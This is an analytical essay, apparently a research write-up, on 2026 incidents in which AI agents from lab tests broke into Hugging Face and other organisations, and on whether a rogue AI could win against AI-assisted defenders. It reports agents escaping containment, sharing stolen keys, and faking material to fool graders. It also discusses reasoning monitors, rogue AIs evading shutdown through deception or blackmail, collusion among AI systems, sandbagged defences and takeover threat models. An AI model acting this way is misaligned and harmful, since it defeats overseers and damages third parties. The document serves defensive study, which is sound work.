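OpenAI believes that a different kind of monitoring would have prevented the break-in. In this approach, another AI system reads the reasoning that OpenAI's models write out as they work and looks for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the current version of this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it has not shown how many false alarms the monitor would have raised.

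OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. On 11 July, 29 minutes passed between an agent uploading its malicious dataset and agents sharing the stolen credentials. If the upload had been the first warning, pausing the activity an hour later would have been too late to protect those credentials, but still more than ten hours before an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's servers.

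Normally, only the company running an agent can read its reasoning, so Hugging Face had to recognise the attack from its effects. It did not know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July.

### Other break-ins

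On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during incorrectly set up tests, in some cases as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. As in OpenAI's case, the tests failed to contain the models, and outsiders were harmed.

The longest known delay in telling a victim may have been in Australia. AI agents got into a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not receive a report until September. By then, many of the detailed logs that could show what the agents did may have been deleted, since organisations often keep them for only a few months.

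A human maintainer stopped another attempt by reading and refusing malicious code that an agent had submitted during AISI's 122 test runs with live internet access. This is some evidence against letting AI systems accept patches from strangers without human review, although one refusal cannot show how often maintainers would notice malicious code. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

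Autonomous attacks have come from criminals as well as laboratories. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack on a real victim, according to Fortune (2026). Ransomware locks or destroys data so that the attacker can demand payment. Sysdig called the agent Jadepuffer and soon found a version that targeted trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Sysdig sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such discoveries. The criminals who used ARTEX also left much of each intrusion to agents.

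### How long the delays were

The table gives the delays that the published dates allow. GTG-1002 is missing because Anthropic did not say when the first intrusion began.

| Incident | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Artifactory | Agents gain administrator rights, 26 June | First alert, 27 June | About a day or less |
| OpenAI's Artifactory | Agents gain administrator rights, 26 June | Artifactory goes offline for repair, 5 July | 9 days |
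| Escape after the rebuild | Agents reach the internet, 8 July | Alert that leads to the shutdown, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Hugging Face | Server reveals secrets, 11 July | Last recorded action, 13 July | 58 hours |
| Hugging Face | Server reveals secrets, 11 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest cases, April | Public disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
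| Medicare portal | Break-in, June | Report to the government, September | About 3 months |

The last two rows give the time to disclosure, so somebody may have noticed those break-ins much earlier. The other rows show that defenders were often quicker to notice something than to stop it. In June, OpenAI had an alert within about a day but let the agents continue for another eight days. On 19 July, OpenAI took hours to act on an alert, while the agents started reading its secrets in less than three hours.

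Hugging Face, the outside victim, ended the intrusion into its systems sooner than OpenAI ended its own agents' escape. The comparison slightly favours Hugging Face, because the agents' activity there was harder to mistake for legitimate work. Hugging Face took 58 hours, which was far better than the 20 days at the American agency but still long compared with the 13 hours the agents needed to gain administrator-level access.

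### Intruders that had little reason to hide

Most of these break-ins began in tests where developers had removed safeguards and asked the models to attack something. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The result is preliminary, but it means that these tests are a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary AI agents attack outsiders.

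The agents' aims also limited the harm. They were pursuing test scores and had no apparent plan to survive or to stay in Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira told Forlini that when the agents tried potentially destructive cloud commands, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An intruder trying to cause damage would have left that setting off, and one trying to remain in the network would probably have taken fewer than 7,677 actions in a day.

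The agents hid some of their activity, mostly from the system that graded them. According to noze, METR's investigators found faked material in 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not alter the logs its monitors use, and that it found little evidence of agents trying to deceive human reviewers. An agent that was trying to deceive them would have reason to attack those logs first.

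The agents left a lasting way in without needing a plan to survive. Keys that had remained in Artifactory's storage since the earlier attack let other agents back in on 19 July. Defenders therefore have to find and replace every stolen key as well as cut off the intruder.

Like the evidence from Google and the FBI, these delays come only from intrusions that somebody found. In a hypothetical case, defenders find four of ten break-ins after a week each and never find the other six. The published average delay would be a week, even though most of the intruders, probably the quietest, were still inside.

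## Whether one rogue AI system's attack becomes easier or harder when both sides have AI

A rogue AI system that was trying to survive or gain power would choose different targets than the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, and would work harder to keep its access. Its chances of success would depend on how it differs from a human attacker and on what other AI systems were doing.

### How a rogue system differs from a human attacker

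A rogue AI system mainly needs computing power and money, which are equally useful wherever they come from, whereas a spy usually needs the files of one particular ministry. The rogue system can therefore choose its targets freely, which Lohn counts among the attacker's advantages. Criminals already have this advantage, since they can pick whichever hospital or school has the weakest defences. A rogue system could use it more fully by running many copies of itself and trying far more targets.

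In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI could run at once. He assumes training it takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. This is a rough projection for around 2036, and it applies to a system that controls all its developer's computers. A system that had escaped to a few hacked servers could run only as many copies as those servers could hold.

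Lohn notes that states hold back from some attacks because they fear retaliation, and that criminals know their protectors will tolerate only so much. A rogue AI system would not share these fears and could not be arrested, but its operators could delete it. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a system that expects deletion and is trying to preserve itself may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Some rogue systems might therefore attack before they were strong enough to win, which would at least warn everyone else.

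A rogue system may also start inside its developer's network, with real credentials and a legitimate reason to be active there. Karnofsky suggests that such systems could exploit flaws in the developer's servers to fake evidence of useful work while pursuing their own aims.

A rogue AI system's main weakness is that it runs on hardware that other people own and can switch off. Karnofsky argues that it could get people to rent servers for it by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them, or could pose as an ordinary customer. The authorities would then not know which machines to switch off. This might work for a while, but large models need many specialised chips, and relatively few companies rent these out in large numbers. Those companies could make this much harder by checking their biggest customers carefully.

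Defenders can also look for the commands that human intruders usually send to a network they have entered. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, says that finding and redirecting such traffic was central to exposing the Russian compromise of SolarWinds' software. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility, needed very few outside instructions, but only because its makers had spent years gathering intelligence on the equipment there. An AI system that could make its own decisions inside the network would need less preparation and no human operator.

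However, Lohn points out that if the model runs on the victim's machines, the victim may notice the memory and processing power it uses. If it runs elsewhere, it has to send data in and out. A defender can easily search a gigabyte of its own software for flaws, but an intruder would risk detection by doing this on the victim's machines or by copying the gigabyte out.

### Whether defence wins in the long run

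*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has an ending in which AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) because the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

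Buterin expects the "endgame" of computer security to favour defenders strongly. If only the attacker has a superintelligent system for finding flaws, the attacker will find many. But once such systems are widely available, developers can run one on every change before release, so the flaws never reach users. He expects flaws to persist in two kinds of software: programs whose purpose is hard to state exactly, and unimportant programs whose makers would rather add features than improve security. He thinks the systems that keep people alive fall into neither group.

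He is probably too quick to dismiss the first exception. Someone has to specify what a water plant's controller should do, and verified systems have failed because of mistakes in their specifications. His evidence is also thin, since it is a trend in bug rates from an AI-generated survey. His better argument is that if AI systems become clever enough to defeat everyone else, similar systems working for defenders should be clever enough to write critical code without such flaws.

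Withers is less optimistic because he thinks complex software has an effectively unlimited number of flaws, so stronger tools will keep finding more. But he limits this claim to the way people develop software now, which Buterin predicts will change. They disagree mainly about whether that change will happen.

Withers also worries that defenders won't be able to afford the best AI. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but the most capable models cost more the longer they run. Suppose an organisation has $1 million to check 1,000 systems, or $1,000 for each. An attacker with a tenth of that budget could spend all $100,000 on one system and search it 100 times as thoroughly.

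Falling prices only partly help defenders. According to Withers, the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but developers keep releasing better models at high prices. Defenders may soon be able to run last year's best model on all their systems, while an attacker runs this year's best model against a single target.

The cost matters less for shared software. OpenAI paid for its search of the Linux kernel once, but everyone who runs Linux can benefit from the fixes. Passwords, connections and configuration mistakes differ between networks, so each owner has to pay to check its own. A rogue system that could choose its targets freely would probably do better exploiting these weaknesses than flaws in shared software.

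### One attacker against many defenders

Lohn explains how defenders benefit from greatly outnumbering attackers. When one organisation discovers a new method of attack, security companies can quickly send a description of it to everyone else's detection software. Attackers who share their methods risk revealing them to defenders. The copies of a rogue system could share methods privately among themselves, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, but each new copy would give defenders another chance to find the board they used.

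Having many defenders also creates a large market for security tools. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI becomes widely available, small organisations could configure their systems as well as the best-defended large companies do. They might even become harder targets, because they have fewer points to attack.

But many organisations may not use such tools in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, makes this objection in the online discussion of Buterin's essay. He asks why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. The comparison is imperfect because security already has paying customers. Even so, after a widely reported attack on French freezers, most exposed control panels outside France remained accessible online.

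Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, fear that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers. They argue that AI agents can be useful to an attacker by excelling in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if they are no better than people at the task itself. Agents might also look for new flaws during an attack, instead of months beforehand.

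Adkins and colleagues also describe how defenders might catch up, though they call all of this speculation. AI could first help specialists find flaws, and then become a routine part of security work and software development. Eventually, organisations might use AI to find and patch flaws in products they had bought, without waiting for the maker. This "self-healing network" would remove one of the main causes of delay. But a customer's patch might be faulty or clash with the maker's next update, and it is unclear who would be liable for the damage.

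A rogue AI system can ignore laws that defenders have to obey. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives this as a reason to doubt the hope, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that good AI will stop bad AI. The owners of a defending AI are liable for what it does, so they might not let it do everything that would work. For example, a company that traces an attack to someone else's server usually can't legally break into that server to shut the attacker down.

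This limits pursuit more than protection, because an owner needs nobody's permission to patch or disconnect its own machines. A cloud company can also cut off a rogue system that rents its servers, if it knows which customer that is. Lohn thinks governments might allow companies to strike back if AI attacks became much harder to stop. But looser rules would also be dangerous. Withers warns that automated counterattacks between states could escalate faster than people could calm them down.

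### Ten thousand hardened targets

Suppose defenders have hardened 10,000 organisations so well that an attack on any one of them has a 0.1% chance of success. If a rogue system attacks each of them once and the results are independent, it has a 99.995% chance of breaking into at least one, and on average it breaks into ten.

Hardening still helps, although it can't keep the system out everywhere on its own. If each attack had a 5% chance of succeeding, the system would get into about 500 organisations and could steal perhaps 50 times as much computing power and money.

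The results are very different if breaking into any one of the 10,000 organisations is not enough for the system, or if the defences share a weakness. In the last column of the table, all the organisations rely on the same defence, which has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that lets the system into all of them.

| What the rogue system needs | Independent defences | One shared defence |
|---|---|---|
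| Any one of the 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| One particular organisation | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At least 50 of the 10,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |
| Five particular organisations | one in a million billion | 0.1% |

When organisations have independent defences, a rogue AI that needs to break into only one of them, no matter which, almost always succeeds, while one that needs to break into many, or into several particular ones, almost never does. A shared defence makes it much harder to break into just any one organisation, but much easier to break into many or into a particular set. If breaking into one organisation does little harm but breaking into thousands would be a disaster, defenders should prefer independent defences, even though some break-ins are then almost certain.

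The example also assumes that failed attacks don't make later ones harder. Suppose instead that each failure has a 1% chance of revealing the system's method, and that defenders everywhere then block it. If the system attacks one organisation at a time, its chance of getting in anywhere before its method is blocked is only about 9%. With ten unrelated methods, the chance rises to about 61%. Sharing warnings can therefore reduce the system's chance of success well below the 99.995% in the example.

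But warnings help only if they arrive in time, and a system that attacked all 10,000 organisations at once might finish before anyone had shared one. In the PaperCut campaign, one attacker entered 78 organisations in an hour. Lohn adds that defenders quickly notice and block a machine that launches too many attacks, so a simultaneous attack on this scale would need many machines. A rogue system might have to start with slower, smaller attacks to get those machines.

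### When any target is enough

Ten hacked organisations could lead to a catastrophe if the rogue system used them to obtain more computers, and those to obtain still more. Karnofsky thinks a modest amount of property safe from shutdown could be enough, because AI systems there could make money, recruit people, develop weapons and break into other computers.

Whether such a foothold grows depends on how quickly defenders remove it. Let R be the average number of new footholds that the system gains from each existing one before defenders shut that one down. A new foothold may be a hacked network or a group of rented servers. If R stays below 1, the attack dies out:

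- total number of footholds = starting number / (1 − R)

If the system starts with ten footholds and R is 0.8, it gains about 40 more before it disappears. If R is 1.2, the number of footholds grows by a fifth each round and reaches about 380 after 20 rounds. A fairly small change in defence can therefore decide whether the system dies out or keeps growing. Defenders who can keep R below 1 don't have to stop the first break-in.

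The effects of different defences on R can multiply. Buterin calculates that if cleaner air cuts the transmission of an engineered disease by a factor of four, rapid testing by three and a stronger immune response by 1.5, together they cut it by a factor of 18. If network separation, quick replacement of stolen keys and checks on cloud customers each halved a rogue AI system's R, an R of 4 would fall to 0.5. In practice the combined effect would probably be smaller, because the system would move to whichever route was still open.

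A single break-in could also cause a disaster directly if it gave the rogue AI control of something dangerous. Lohn observes that an attacker who only wants havoc in one area can attack the power grid, the dam and the fire service together, and needs only one attack to work. Owners can limit the damage by keeping backups and manual controls and leaving the most dangerous equipment off the internet, so that there are fewer places where one successful attack would be enough to cause a disaster.

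This protection could weaken as people hand over more work to AI. Lohn gives the example of self-driving cars without steering wheels, which nobody could drive by hand during an attack. Even where manual controls remain, people may forget how to use them.

### When the attacker needs particular targets

To overpower humanity by hacking, a rogue system would have to defeat many particular targets at about the same time, including armed forces, police and other countries' defences. This is where Buterin has the best case. He names three conditions for defence to succeed:

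- Local authorities control physical security, and one AI system doesn't control all of them.
- The attacking AI can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them.
- It doesn't control information so completely that people stop trying to defend themselves.

He adds that defenders could deter an attack without being able to stop it completely. An AI system that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. This deterrence would work less well on a system that expected its operators to delete it next month.

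Karnofsky replies that the attacker may not have to break into these targets. If companies and governments use AI widely, AI systems may already operate many of the robots, drones and weapons. The attacker would then need those systems to cooperate, or at least to do nothing.

### Defenders that fail together or change sides

Defending AI systems may unintentionally share flaws. Lohn warns that if a few AI systems protect most organisations, a weakness in their methods or preferred settings could expose many targets at once. A rogue system might be a copy of the model that protects its targets. It could then practise against another copy in private and use only the attacks that copy missed.

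Using models from different developers should help, though perhaps less than expected. Abram Demski argues in the discussion of Buterin's essay that even hundreds of leading AI companies would all train their systems with similar methods and data. He doesn't measure how often such systems fail together, which probably varies with the task.

Withers raises the related question of whether a stronger AI system finds every flaw that a weaker one finds. Weaker human researchers sometimes notice flaws that stronger ones have missed. If AI systems are similar, even a weak rogue system will find some openings, but defenders will also gain more from adding a second, different model, even a weaker one.

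Defending systems might also side with the attacker. Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments would not create a balance of power if the AI systems worked together toward aims that conflicted with ours. The outcome would then depend on the resources of all the AI systems compared with those of all the people. He assumes this cooperation to explore its consequences, and does not argue in the essay that it is likely.

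Karnofsky gives a reason to think that, without that assumption, other AI systems make a rogue's attack harder. He says a world with very few AI systems could in many ways be more dangerous, because a single rogue could copy itself with little competition for servers. In a world with many AI systems, other users would already occupy many of those servers, and some of the systems would be looking for intruders.

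Lukas Finnveden, in the same discussion as Demski, thinks that several misaligned superintelligent systems would probably have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another participant doubts this, because if three systems split everything equally, one of them might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for 80%. Thane Ruthenis answers that people could not enforce such a deal, and that the AI system would betray them once it no longer needed them. But the AI systems would have a similar problem with one another, unless they could check one another's intentions better than people can.

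The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that AI systems can cooperate without permission, even when they run on different models. However, the agents were working on the same kind of test, and OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents. Nothing in the two companies' accounts suggests that a defending AI joined the agents.

An AI system could also help an attacker by doing defensive work badly. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, suggests that misaligned systems might build many impressive defences but neglect the ones that could stop them. Tom Davidson replies that a company could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas, compare these with the AI's list, and treat any excellent idea the AI missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on which omissions were suspicious. Software allows a clearer test, because engineers can plant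 flaws and see whether the AI reports them. But a system that recognised the test could report the planted flaws and still ignore real ones.

Some defences don't depend on a loyal AI system. A disconnected controller stays disconnected whatever the monitoring AI does, and a gateway can enforce a simple rule without any AI. Buterin prefers such measures, which he calls "armor the sheep", to hunting down every attacker. Kokotajlo agrees in principle but says that armour isn't always practical. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. Software is probably easier to protect this way than people, because one good design can protect millions of machines.

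### The transition and the long run

Withers judged in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. He named three developments that could reverse this: rising costs of running the best models, full automation of attacks, and AI systems that remain unreliable. He still considered an AI that could carry out a whole attack speculative. Fourteen months later, Google reported that exploit_agent had automated every step from reading a patch to launching the exploit, so full automation has at least partly arrived.

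Lohn lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict. Some of the effects Lohn and Withers describe should fade as defenders adapt, and others could last. The table sorts six of them by how long they seem likely to matter.

| Effect | Who benefits | How long it is likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can use unreliable AI tools, but defenders can't risk breaking their own systems | Attacker | Until the tools become reliable |
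| Organisations are more vulnerable while they switch to new systems | Attacker | During each change |
| Small organisations gain expert help | Defender | Increasingly, as AI becomes reliable and cheap |
| Developers design whole classes of flaw out of software | Defender | Increasingly, as they replace old software |
| Attackers choose their targets | Attacker | Permanently |
| Many organisations rely on the same AI systems | Attacker, if it needs many targets | As long as they keep doing so |

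Most of the benefits for defenders arrive late, which gives an attacker a reason to strike early. Withers argues that a weaker country might attack before a stronger one has finished adopting a new technology. The same reasoning applies to a rogue system that expects defences to improve or a newer model to replace it.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far defenders can safely fall behind. Kokotajlo fears six months would be too much, and would feel more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Davidson thinks six months might not matter, because building factories and other equipment takes years. His argument is stronger for an attack that needs new weapons than for one that needs only software. In Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, OpenAI's newer model succeeded about twice as often as the earlier one, so even one new model can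 make a large difference.

The gap may also widen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin says that if every AI system grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, so defenders with ten times the rogue system's resources would keep that advantage. If the growth rate keeps rising, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. This would help defenders against a rogue that started small, but not against one that was already the most capable system in the world. Buterin's worst case is a sudden discovery that puts one system far ahead of all the others.

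Even if each attack becomes harder, there may be more of them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the number of AI systems able to improve themselves will probably keep growing unless someone prevents it. If each of 100 such systems independently had a 1% chance of going rogue in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63%. Defenders would then have to prepare for repeated attacks, possibly from systems using different methods.

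### When each answer holds

AI on both sides should make the attack harder if the rogue system needs to breach many targets, or several particular ones, and their defences are independent. This also requires defenders to have AI nearly as good as the attacker's and to have used it to fix their systems before the attack. Even an attacker that can use any target will eventually lose all its footholds if defenders can remove them faster than it gains new ones.

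The attack should become easier if the rogue system needs only one success, either because that success gives it control of something dangerous or because it can keep expanding from there. It also becomes easier if the rogue system is far ahead of the defenders' AI, if one flaw lets it through most of their defences, or if the AI systems the defenders depend on help the attacker. In the last two cases, adding more copies of the same defending AI would help little and could make matters worse.

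When both sides have AI, a rogue system might find it easier to get its first few servers, because some badly defended network is nearly always available, but harder to use them to take control of anything important. Those first servers are easiest to get while many organisations are still installing the defences that could later contain the system.
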